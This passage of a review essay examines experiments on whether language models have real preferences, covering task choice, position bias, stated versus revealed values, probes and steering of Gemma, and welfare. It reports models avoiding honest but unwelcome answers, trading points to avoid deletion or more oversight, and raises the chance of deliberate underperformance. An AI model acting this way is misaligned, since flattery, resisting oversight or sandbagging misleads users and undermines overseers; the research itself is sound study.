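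### Choosing a task and then doing it

GPT-4o gets neither the car nor the money, whatever it answers. Its choices are hypothetical, meaning that the chooser won't receive or carry out what it picks. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) aimed to study incentivised choices, which have consequences for the chooser. They gave 20 models from 10 providers pairs of tasks, and required each model to name its choice on the first line of its reply and then start work on that task.

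They use "preference" to mean a disposition to choose one thing over another. They say this lets them avoid the question of whether AI systems are conscious or feel pleasure. The definition fits the behavioural view and would also suit Guala.

In the first experiment, models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as converting 20 temperatures or 40. Three of the tasks were tedious (converting temperatures, sorting words alphabetically and writing Roman numerals) and three were creative (writing crossword clues, metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms). When a tedious task and a creative task required the same amount of text, models were usually more likely to choose the shorter version of the tedious task than of the creative one.

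This gap was larger in more capable models, with a correlation of 0.83 among the nine that always reason before answering and a less certain 0.58 among the nine that don't. Wang and colleagues call the pattern tedium aversion. They argue that it is unlikely to be an intended result of training, since many people want AI to do their tedious work.

Another explanation may be that the model learned in training to avoid mistakes, in which case it might choose the shorter list whether or not it found the work tedious. All three tedious tasks have right or wrong answers, while all three creative tasks are open-ended, and forty conversions offer twice as many chances to make a mistake as twenty. Researchers could separate the two explanations by using tasks that are tedious but impossible to get wrong, such as copying out the same word.

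The second experiment used 200 questions in ten categories. Wang and colleagues took 180 from Quora. To get the other 20, they invited models to write about anything they liked, then had another model invent casual questions that would elicit similar essays. An essay about fungi, for example, led to a question about what was so special about them. Models nearly always preferred these "leisure" questions, often by hundreds of Elo points. Explaining concepts and troubleshooting came next, while product recommendations and ethical judgements ranked low for all 20 models.

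The result for leisure questions is informative because two different procedures, writing freely and choosing between questions, pointed to the same topics. Such agreement is not guaranteed, since people often choose one bet but put a higher price on another.

Wang and colleagues also used a larger set of 514 questions to estimate the effect of particular features. A question lost about 310 Elo points if its honest answer was likely to be unwelcome to the person asking, which is enough to reduce an even chance of being chosen to 14 per cent. They call this covert sycophancy, and suggest that training to please users may have turned open flattery into this hidden form.

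The avoidance is striking, but the experiment didn't measure sycophancy. A doctor who prefers giving good news may still tell every patient the truth. A test for sycophancy would need to examine what the models say when they have no other question to answer. The labels are also uncertain, because the models assigned them and agreed with one another only moderately.

In the third experiment, models chose between 180 tasks from GDPval, a collection of realistic work tasks from 44 occupations. Professional, scientific and technical work ranked highest and real estate lowest. To save money, Wang and colleagues cut the work off after 300 tokens (words or pieces of words) without telling the models beforehand. Models agreed less about these tasks than about the questions, with a median correlation between two models' rankings of 0.53 for sectors of work and 0.79 for categories of question.

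Wang and colleagues think many of these preferences are emergent, meaning that training objectives don't easily explain them. For example, nobody seems to have trained a model to dislike real estate. But the claim is still a conjecture, because they couldn't test models from before the final stages of training, and real estate tasks might share some other feature that the models avoid.

Anthropic runs similar tests on its own models. Its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, includes task preferences in its assessment of model welfare. According to *Task Preferences*, a summary of that part of the card, Anthropic had models choose between two tasks at a time from a set of 3,600 synthetic tasks. The best predictors of a model's choices were how helpful, harmless and difficult the tasks were. Mythos Preview favoured difficult tasks more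 than any other model in the comparison. It was also the first with a statistically significant preference for tasks that gave it more agency, such as complex ones it could explore on its own.

Anthropic trains its models to be helpful and harmless, so their choice of helpful and harmless tasks is not surprising. Their preference for difficult tasks is harder to explain. Wang and colleagues note that Anthropic's cards cover only one family of models and five features of tasks. Anthropic has published more cards since then, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), found few surprises in the welfare assessment of a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2. In an earlier post, *Mythos 5.1, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5*, he warned that what models say about their own welfare depends heavily on the circumstances of the conversation. Task choices avoid part of this problem because the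 model doesn't have to describe itself, though choices can depend on circumstances too.

### Does position bias count as incoherence?

Wang and colleagues also found that more capable models had fewer cycles in their preferences. They compared questions in sets of ten, one from each category, and checked every group of three within each set. Across the 20 models, the correlation between capability and the frequency of cycles was −0.67.

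Some of this trend comes from position bias. If a model always picked the first question it saw, its choices would look random because the order was random, and about a quarter of the groups would form cycles. Some of the real models came close to this. On the work tasks, Llama 3.3 70B favoured the first option by 964 Elo points, which multiplied the odds of choosing it by 257.

When Wang and colleagues left out the six models with the strongest position bias on questions, the correlation weakened to −0.60. The correlation between the models' ranks weakened more, from −0.65 to −0.43, which could well be chance with so few models. On the work tasks they had to leave out seven models, and the correlation among the other 13 was only −0.25. They suggest that weak models with strong position bias may have inflated the trend on those tasks.

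They still regard the results for all 20 models as more representative, because intransitive choices are incoherent whatever causes them. Mazeika and colleagues would presumably describe the model that always picks the first question as indifferent between all the questions. Thoma's version of the behavioural view seems to imply that, if the model registers the order and this affects its choices, its options are "this question, listed first" and "that question, listed second". The model then consistently prefers whatever comes first.

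Which description is best depends on what we want to know. Someone who could exploit the inconsistency, like the dealer in stamps, would not care what caused it. But if we want to know whether capable models rank the content of questions more consistently, we should remove the position effect. Once we do, the evidence for a trend in cycles is fair for questions and weak for work tasks.

More capable models also had more decisive preferences, with correlations of 0.51 for questions and 0.55 for work tasks. Wang and colleagues calculated the correlations from scores that already accounted for position, so position bias can't have inflated them in the same way.

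### When does a choice reveal a preference?

Several researchers say they study "revealed preferences" in language models, but they use the term differently. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) treated a model's answer to a general question as its stated preference, and its choice in a described scenario as its revealed preference. For example, they asked whether it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. They then told the model that it was controlling a car about to hit five pedestrians, and asked whether it should swerve and hit one person, or two people in another version.

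They wrote 23 general questions, ten paraphrases of each, and several scenarios for each question. They then compared the share of answers that endorsed a principle in general with the share that followed it in the scenarios. The two shares differed by an average of 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Wang and colleagues object that these scenarios are just as hypothetical as the general questions. The model wasn't controlling a car, and the scenario was not "an actual choice that the model plausibly inferred it was facing". Some of the differences between the model's answers may also not be contradictions. Someone can accept one death to save five and still hesitate over two. In another example, Gu and colleagues asked the model whether people put looks before money when choosing a partner, then asked it to imagine being Peter and say which of two women he liked.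 The general question is about what most people do, so the model's answer doesn't commit it to anything about Peter.

The objection seems right, but Wang and colleagues' standard is less behavioural than their definition of preference, because whether a model plausibly inferred that it faced an actual choice depends on what it believed. An observer who sees only the prompt and the answer must judge what the model believed before counting the choice as revealing a preference.

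It is also unclear how much researchers learn by making a model do the task it chooses. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiment, the roulette rule gave students a reason to name honest prices because they wanted the money. Having to do the task gives a model a similar reason only if it already cares which task it does. If it doesn't care, its choice still determines what it does next, but it has no more at stake than in the hypothetical choice between a car and $3,000. Researchers could test this by giving models the same pairs of tasks with and without the requirement to do the chosen one. If the models ranked the tasks the same way in both conditions, hypothetical choices would be an easier substitute for real ones.

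In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) show that the way researchers ask questions can create or remove a gap between stated and revealed preferences. They tested 24 models on 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy. They asked each model which of two values it put first to get its stated ranking, and used its choices in 3,000 described dilemmas to get its revealed ranking. These dilemmas are hypothetical by Wang and colleagues' standard. In some conditions the models had to pick a side, and in others they could also answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends".

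| Stated preferences | Revealed preferences | Agreement between the two rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Must choose | Must choose | Varies widely between models |
| May decline | Must choose | Much higher |
| May decline | May decline | Near zero or negative for many models |

For one large Llama model, the correlation between how it ranked values in the abstract and how it ranked them through its choices in dilemmas rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7 when the model could decline to give an abstract ranking. Mahajan and colleagues explain that this option filters out weak preferences, so the remaining answers are a better guide to what the model does in the dilemmas.

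The collapse in correlation in the last row is harder to interpret, because Mahajan and colleagues dropped all neutral answers before ranking the values. If a model answers "Depends" in 95 per cent of the 3,000 dilemmas, only 150 choices remain to rank 16 values, which form 120 pairs. A low correlation may then mean that there was too little data to compare the rankings, and Mahajan and colleagues call the correlation an unreliable summary in such cases.

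"Depends" is also a sensible answer to an abstract question about privacy and truthfulness, for the same reason that many people can't say whether they prefer coffee to beer. But some models also gave neutral answers in nearly all the detailed dilemmas, where they had much more information. Those models may have no settled ranking of the two actions.

This is a serious objection to treating every forced answer as a preference, as *Utility Engineering* comes close to doing. But forcing a model to choose doesn't by itself make its answers fit a single ranking. Utilities fitted to GPT-4o's answers about some pairs predicted 92 per cent of its answers about others, which they could not have done if it had answered arbitrarily. The model probably leans consistently one way on most pairs, though it might decline to choose on many of them if it could.

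### Medical decisions under uncertainty

None of the studies so far separates what a model wants from what it believes. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, tried to separate the two using medical cases. They gave each of four models a description of a patient and asked for the probability that the patient had a certain condition. In a separate conversation, they asked the model to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision. They then looked for the penalties for a false alarm, a missed illness and a deferral that best explained the model's decisions.

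Suppose a false alarm has a loss of 1, a missed illness a loss of 4, and a deferral a loss of 0.5. If the probability of illness is p, the expected loss is 1 − p for diagnosing it, 4p for ruling it out, and 0.5 for deferring. The model should rule the illness out when p is below 0.125, diagnose it when p is above 0.5, and defer in between. If it starts diagnosing at 0.3 instead, a deferral must be 0.7 times as bad for it as a false alarm.

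The table shows how often each model made the best decision, given the probabilities it had reported and various estimates of its costs. In the last column, the decision prompt included the model's own probability estimate.

| Model | Costs the model reported | Costs fitted to its decisions | Fitted costs, with its probability in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
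| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

The models were fairly coherent, but they described their own priorities badly. Yamin and colleagues also found that telling a model which costs to use usually shifted its decisions in the right direction, though often by too little or too much, and sometimes shifted them the wrong way.

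The coherence figures may somewhat overstate how coherent the models' choices are. In some settings a model deferred almost every time, and a very low cost of deferral fits that behaviour whatever the model believes about each patient. Like Ben's purchases, such decisions are consistent but do little to test coherence. The last column also needs care, because including the probability in the prompt raised the fitted cost of deferral as well as making the decisions more consistent. The models' decisions were orderly under each prompt but implied different preferences.

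The method also relies on the models' reports of their beliefs. Yamin and colleagues added random errors to the reported probabilities and found that this hardly changed the fitted costs. But random errors tend to cancel out, and the fitted costs could still be wrong if a model systematically overstated the risk of illness. As with Nora's bets on the rain, a mistake about probabilities can easily pass for a difference in what someone values.

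### What a stable ordering establishes

A simple rule can produce orderly choices. A program that always picked the option that came first alphabetically would have complete and transitive preferences and no position bias. Its choices would fit a utility function better than GPT-4o's do, but few people would say that it valued the options it picked more than the others.

We can rule out this explanation for GPT-4o, because its ordering of the options depends on what they mean. Mazeika and colleagues asked their questions in seven languages, and the model's utilities stayed much the same. Changing the spelling, wording and labels also had little effect, as did placing the questions inside long records of software work.

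On the behavioural view, that is nearly enough for GPT-4o to have preferences. The pattern must also extend to choices nobody has tested, and successful predictions about new pairs support this. But defenders of the view still have to say which pattern is the model's. Mazeika and colleagues also told a model to answer as various politicians, and calculated utilities for each. The rankings for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump had a correlation of only 0.13. Treating the instructions as part of the options would give the model a single pattern of choice covering every role, but that pattern wouldn't show what the model itself prefers. A defender could instead pick out the choices it makes without instructions, arguing that these best predict its ordinary behaviour.

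The politicians cause a different problem for mentalists. A model can apparently rank outcomes as Sanders would without wanting what Sanders wants, so it might also rank them as a helpful assistant would without wanting what such an assistant would want. Hausman could answer that a preference is only a ranking that influences choices, but by that standard a model has Sanders's preferences while it plays him. If he requires more, a stable ordering can't show that the model has it. The ordering does make it unlikely that the model follows a separate rule for each pair, since GPT-4o's answers on about 7 per cent of the possible pairs were enough to predict most of its answers on others. But the model might still work out each comparison only when asked, as people seem to do with unfamiliar bets.

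For Guala, an agent's preferences should respond to how much it must do or give up to satisfy them. Wang and colleagues varied the length of tasks, but only offered choices between two lengths of the same task, so we don't know how many temperatures a model would convert to avoid a real estate task. If it would convert 160 but not 1,000, the low ranking of real estate would look much more like the hermit crab's attachment to a good shell.

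Functionalists who rely on everyday psychology would also want to know how the model behaves when it can't choose its task. A person who dislikes real estate work will probably put less effort into it, or at least be glad when it is over. If a model ranked real estate work last but did it as well as its other tasks, the ranking would still predict its choices, but these functionalists would have reason to doubt that the ranking was a preference.

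## Whether language models' measured preferences guide what they do

If a model's ranking of outcomes affected only its answers to questions like "A or B?", we could learn little from it about the model's other behavior. In 2025 and 2026, several groups tested whether models also act on their rankings in other ways. One group looked inside the models for what produces their choices.

### Working for a preferred outcome

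Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first had seven language models choose between pairs of outcomes, as in *Utility Engineering*. Most of the outcomes were about saving the lives of animals or of people of a particular religion or nationality, and the rest were government policies. Utilities fitted to each model's choices predicted 94.4 per cent of its choices between other pairs.

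The models then wrote essays, grant proposal abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor promised to fund an outcome, such as saving 60 giant pandas, if the model's piece won. Each model wrote one piece for an outcome in the top third of its own ranking and one for an outcome in the bottom third, with the rest of the prompt unchanged. Three other language models, which did not see the promise, judged which piece was better.

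If models work harder for outcomes they prefer, the pieces they write for those outcomes should win clearly more than half of their comparisons. Zhou and Ackerman compared the effect of changing the outcome with the effects of three other changes to the prompt, excluding ties.

| Piece written with | Compared with | How often it won |
|---|---|---|
| A high-ranked outcome | A low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
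| An instruction to try as hard as possible | No such instruction | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class essayist" (or translator, and so on) | "You are a skilled essayist" | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% |

The first figure is close enough to 50 per cent to be chance, and no model did reliably better for its preferred outcomes on any of the four tasks. Zhou and Ackerman infer that the rankings are not desires that motivate models the way similar preferences motivate people and animals. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a post about the experiment, goes a little further, suggesting the assumption that these models have no desires until someone finds evidence that they do.

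### Other ways to explain the result

Compared with the standard prompt, the instruction to try hard improved the writing in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, so the models could write better than they did with the standard prompt. High-ranked outcomes did not lead them to do so.

However, the models may have taken the instruction not to write "a default or merely adequate essay" as a description of the essay the user wanted, rather than as a request to try harder. Their essays came out about 17 words longer, with more rare words. If they were simply matching a description, they could write better essays, but they weren't holding back effort that a prize might have released.

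Even an agent with real desires may work equally hard for two prizes it values differently. Suppose that trying harder would raise its chance of winning from 50 to 60 per cent. The extra effort then gains it, on average, a tenth of the prize's utility. If the effort itself lowers the agent's utility by 0.5, it will try harder for a prize worth 10, since it gains 1, but not for a prize worth 2, since it gains only 0.2. If the effort doesn't lower its utility, it will do its best for both. Most of the low-ranked outcomes still involved saving a life, so a model that cared about them and lost nothing by trying harder would have had reason to do its best every time.

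The models may also not have believed that a sponsor would pay. A reader of the post raised this objection. The reply was that harmful outcomes did affect the writing, although they appeared in the same kind of prompt, and that the models' written reasoning seemed to show belief in the promise much more often than doubt. The reasoning is the better evidence, because one of the harmful outcomes was research on bioweapons to attack ethnic groups, and a model trained to avoid that subject might write worse as soon as it came up, whether or not it believed in the sponsor.

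Alternatively, models may hold back when an outcome is bad but not try harder when it is good. The piece for the preferred outcome did not reliably win more often as the gap in utility between the two outcomes grew, but it won 57.3 per cent of the time in the tenth of comparisons with the biggest gaps. The post attributes this to policies that the models ranked very low and apparently wrote worse for. Such reluctance would be a kind of motive. Zhou and Ackerman could test for it by having models rank the harmful outcomes along with the others, to see whether the writing gets worse as the ranking falls.

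The experiment is good evidence that models don't try harder for outcomes they rank as good, at least in short writing tasks. The claim that these rankings are not desires is harder to assess, because we don't know how much better people would write to save elephants than to save cockroaches.

### Advice, refusals and accuracy

Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, found that preferences predict some behaviours much better than others. They had five leading models, which they did not name, compare 72 possible donation recipients, and used the comparisons to rank the recipients for each model. In separate conversations, the models advised a user which of two recipients to give to. Each model's advice closely followed its ranking, with correlations between 0.94 and 0.98.

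That is not very surprising, because "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I give to?" are nearly the same question. The refusals are more informative. The models often declined to give advice, and all five did so more often when they ranked the recipients low, although nobody had told them to act on their preferences.

The models then answered yes-or-no questions about short passages and were told that a correct answer would help win money for one of the recipients. Two models were more accurate when the money would go to recipients they preferred, one was less accurate, and two showed no clear difference. The effects were tiny. In one of the two models that did better, accuracy rose from 88.9 per cent for the least preferred recipients to 89.5 per cent for the most preferred. Slama and colleagues found no effect on longer tasks that required web searches or hacking skills, but they ran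 too few of these to detect a small effect.

They suggest two explanations. Training models to be helpful may override their preferences when a user needs a correct answer. Alternatively, the rankings may only reflect associations learned from text, which are strong enough to shape an opinion but not to produce much effort. If helpfulness training is responsible, models with less of it should show larger differences in accuracy.

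Abels and colleagues likewise found that models gave the environment much less weight in games than in one-off tests of preference.

### What models will give up

Guala measures preference partly by what an agent will sacrifice. In *Beyond Mimicry* (2025), Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck used a game to test what language models will sacrifice. The model chose 1, 2 or 3 and earned that many points. Choosing 3 also brought a penalty, such as reduced computing power, more human oversight or deletion, with its severity set from 0 to 10. In another version, choosing 2 earned the model free time. A model that has preferences about both points and deletion should choose 3 when the threat of deletion is slight and a lower number when it is severe.

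Eight models each faced six kinds of penalty or reward, making 48 combinations. The model's choices changed smoothly or switched cleanly at some level of severity in only five of these. Another 17 showed weaker or more irregular changes, and 26 showed no trade-off. Claude Opus 4.1 gave up points to avoid even the mildest threat of deletion but ignored everything else. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted mild threats of deletion and switched to avoiding the threat about halfway up the severity scale.

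Mikaelson and colleagues also told the models that they were playing the final round. A model that avoided deletion only to earn more points later would then have no reason to avoid it. The results did not consistently fit that explanation.

They conclude that the models lack unified preferences. But a model that always takes 3 points may rank points above everything else on offer, especially since the prompt had told it that its goal was to maximise points. Its choices would then fit a single ranking, though they would not show how it ranks deletion against oversight. Wang and colleagues add that these are stated preferences, since no model faced the consequences of its answers.

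### Whether models know what sways them

Perhaps we could predict a model's behaviour better by asking it what matters to it. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, gave models choices such as one between two drugs, each with a low, medium or high rating for efficacy, safety, durability and how easily patients keep taking it. They fitted a weight to each attribute and calculated its contribution to each choice:

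contribution = weight × (drug A's level − drug B's level).

Suppose the weights are 1.5 for efficacy and 1 for safety. Drug A is one level better than drug B on efficacy, two levels worse on safety, and otherwise the same. Efficacy then contributes 1.5 in favour of A, and safety contributes 2 in favour of B. The model should usually choose B, and safety drives the choice.

The fitted weights predicted 80.4 per cent of new choices, but the attribute the models named as having mattered most matched the calculated one only 61 per cent of the time.

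This probably understates how accurately the models identify what sways their choices. When the weights predict the wrong choice, the calculated attribute favours the drug the model rejected, so the model is unlikely to name it. If the models never name it in these cases, all the matches come from the 80.4 per cent of cases where the prediction was right, and the models named the calculated attribute in about 76 per cent of those. They were still often wrong, and Yamin and colleagues also found that models describe their own priorities badly in medical decisions.

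### Looking for a preference inside the model

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma-3-27B, a Google language model. They had it choose between two tasks at a time from a pool of 6,000 and used its choices to fit a utility to each task. They then showed it one task at a time and recorded its activations, the lists of numbers it computes as it processes text.

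They used these to train a linear probe, which gives each number in a task's list of activations a weight so that the weighted sum, or score, is as close as possible to the task's utility. Real lists contain thousands of numbers, but in a two-number example with activations (3, 1) and weights (2, −1), the score is 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5. The weights also define a direction in which researchers can push the activations. Adding half of (2, −1) to the activations gives (4, 0.5) and raises the score to 7.5. Subtracting (2, −1) from the original activations gives (1, 2) and lowers the score to 0.

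The probe's scores correlated with the utilities at about 0.87 on tasks it had not seen. This correlation alone does not show that Gemma represents how good a task is. If Gemma tends to choose maths problems and avoid harmful requests, a probe could predict its choices just by detecting maths and harm.

To check this, Gilg and colleagues trained another probe to predict the same utilities from a text encoder, a separate model that represents the content of a text. This probe predicted Gemma's preferences less accurately. In a more informative test, they kept the tasks the same but changed Gemma's preferences by telling it to play an evil character. They then compared harmful tasks with harmless versions of them. The table shows how much higher each probe scored the harmful versions, on average.

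| Probe | Gemma as its usual assistant | Gemma as the evil character |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on Gemma's activations | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Trained on the text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

Only the probe on Gemma's activations reversed its ranking, although the text encoder had processed the same conversations, including the instructions to be evil. So the probe seems to detect something about how Gemma evaluates a task in its current role. However, the ranking reversed only when the researchers took readings after a response that carried out the task. When they took them right after the request, or used a larger model, Qwen-3.5-122B, the gap shrank but did not reverse.

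Gilg and colleagues also tested whether the direction affects choices. They offered Gemma two tasks, added the direction to the activations for one task's words, and subtracted it from the other's. When the change was large enough, Gemma chose the task they had added it to about 99 per cent of the time. When they swapped the addition and subtraction, it chose that task about 1 per cent of the time. A random direction of the same size had no effect, which helps rule out the possibility that any large disturbance would change Gemma's choices, much as a strong current through monkeys' brains made their choices erratic. The method did not work on Qwen.

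### Valuation or a trace of the choice

The probe was trained on tasks presented to Gemma one at a time, with no alternatives, so its score can't just reflect a choice between tasks that Gemma has already begun to make.

The score could still reflect something other than valuation, such as Gemma's confidence that it will do the task well. *The Value Axis* (2026) describes a different direction, which indicates whether a model is on the right track. Training a model to prefer certain words raised those words' scores along this direction, and steering along it changed the model's stated confidence. Preference and confidence may therefore be hard to separate inside a model. Researchers could try to separate them in Gemma with tasks it can do perfectly but rarely chooses.

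A more serious problem is that Gemma may not normally use the direction to choose. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026), an assessment of evidence for good and bad states in language models, points out that removing the direction barely changed Gemma's ordinary choices. In the example with two numbers, removing the direction gives every task a score of 0, so if Gemma chose by comparing these scores, it should have had no basis for choosing.

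Gemma may store the same information in several places, since Gilg and colleagues found other, independent directions that also predict its preferences. Alternatively, the direction may influence choices when researchers alter it, but not normally. Researchers could test this by simultaneously removing all the directions that carry the information. If Gemma still made its usual choices, that would suggest it computes the valuation but doesn't need it to make them.

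### Whose preferences are they?

Gemma's preferences changed when it played an evil character, so it is not obvious that either set of preferences belongs to the model. Gilg and colleagues compared seven personas, including the usual assistant. The evil character's utilities correlated at −0.15 with the assistant's, but the scores of a probe trained on the assistant's preferences correlated at 0.24 with the evil character's utilities. If the probe had learned only what the assistant likes, the second correlation should also have been slightly negative. The positive correlation is weak, but it suggests that the two personas partly share a way of representing what they prefer.

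Steering also worked under every persona tested, and it could make the evil persona choose harmless tasks. The direction therefore probably does more than make Gemma follow its instructions more closely.

If the engineer replaced Eve's utilities with a friend's, the calculator that chooses her music would use the same method to score songs, but the preferences would be the friend's. Likewise, finding the part of Gemma that scores tasks doesn't show that Gemma has preferences of its own. Gilg and colleagues looked for preferences that all the personas shared and found no clear sign of any.

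A model shows the usual assistant's preferences when nobody has given it a role, but the assistant is also a character that developers trained it to play. A model can also take on a preference from much less than a description of a character. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) told models about two currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas, and mentioned that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. Since 12 is more than 11, this is no evidence that people like Tenits more, but the models still tended to favour Tenits.

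### What the two main results mean together

The findings of Zhou and Ackerman need not conflict with those of Gilg and colleagues, because they concern different models and different kinds of preference. In Gilg and colleagues' study, Gemma chose tasks that it would then do. Zhou and Ackerman's models ranked distant outcomes that they could supposedly bring about by writing well. An agent could care which task it does without caring about distant outcomes, such as what happens to pandas.

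On Hausman's account, preferences among outcomes should combine with beliefs to shape what an agent does, and the writing experiment tested whether this happens in language models. If the models believed the promise and thought effort would help, their answers about lives and policies were probably not preferences in his sense. Gemma's ranking of tasks is a better candidate, though its role in ordinary choices remains uncertain after the experiment in which researchers removed the direction.

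A defender of the behavioural view has to decide whether writing a better essay counts as a choice. If it does, the models' choices do not fit a single ranking of outcomes. If it doesn't, the models still have very orderly preferences, but these cover little more than what they pick when asked to choose. The second answer is consistent, but it makes the models' preferences much less useful than people's for predicting behaviour.

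Functionalists can point out that pushing Gemma's activations in one direction changes its choices between many tasks, as changing one number does in Eve's calculator. That may be enough for Beck, who takes the role of preferences from economic theory. Functionalists who rely on everyday psychology also expect preferences to affect effort. Zhou and Ackerman's models choose saving elephants over saving cockroaches but don't try harder to do it, so these functionalists have reason to doubt that the models prefer it. Guala could accept that the models have some dispositions to choose and ask engineers to explain why these don't affect effort.

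Researchers could combine the two experiments by adding Gemma's direction to the words that describe the prize in a writing competition. If the essays improved, this would suggest that valuation can affect effort but that a promised prize doesn't normally trigger it. If they didn't improve, even though the same intervention controlled which task Gemma chose, the direction would probably help Gemma select tasks rather than motivate it generally.

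### Predicting what models will do

For now, the best way to predict what a model will do in a new setting is to test it in a very similar one. A model's measured preference rankings predict its advice well but its accuracy poorly, and giving the model a new persona can reverse the rankings.

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that apparently misaligned rankings are not necessarily a safety concern. This is reasonable if the worry is that a model will secretly write worse for outcomes it ranks low. But some of the models they tested valued the lives of Christians less than those of atheists. If a charity asked such a model where to send aid, the ranking would probably predict its answer, since Slama and colleagues found that donation advice follows these rankings closely.

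The results also don't rule out that a model would underperform on purpose to get something it wanted. Zhou and Ackerman did not test the most advanced models, and Slama and colleagues kept the models' reasoning to a minimum. A model that can plan over a long task has more opportunity to connect what it does now with an outcome it prefers.

### What this implies for welfare

*Do LLMs Have Desires?* argues that because the rankings don't motivate behaviour, they aren't evidence that models have emotions or good and bad experiences. That seems right, but it doesn't show that models lack such experiences. Berridge's rats still liked things they no longer wanted, so a model's lack of effort doesn't rule out liking.

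Gilg and colleagues are cautious about inferring that a being has experiences that feel good or bad because it represents things as good or bad for it. According to some theories, such representations are necessary for those experiences but not sufficient. *Do bots feel bad?* considers a common scale of value only weak evidence of states that work like pleasure or pain.

*Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (Berg and Kaiser, 2026) provides evidence that may be more relevant to welfare. Berg and Kaiser pushed models' activations towards states that the models describe as good or bad, and found that this affected later choices even when the visible text was identical. When the models had tools to steer themselves, they regularly removed a bad state that the researchers had imposed, but did not tend to give themselves a good one. The effect on choices was nearly absent in a model before preference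 training and emerged during it. Berg and Kaiser say it remains unclear whether any experience accompanies these states.

Even if models have welfare, satisfying their preferences might not be a simple way to protect it. Gilg and colleagues suggest that a being whose life can go well or badly probably needs fairly consistent preferences, which makes a persona a better candidate for having welfare than the model that produces it. The assistant and the evil character would then have different and partly opposed interests, although the same model produces both. A developer who wanted to satisfy "the model's" preferences would have to choose which persona's preferences to satisfy.
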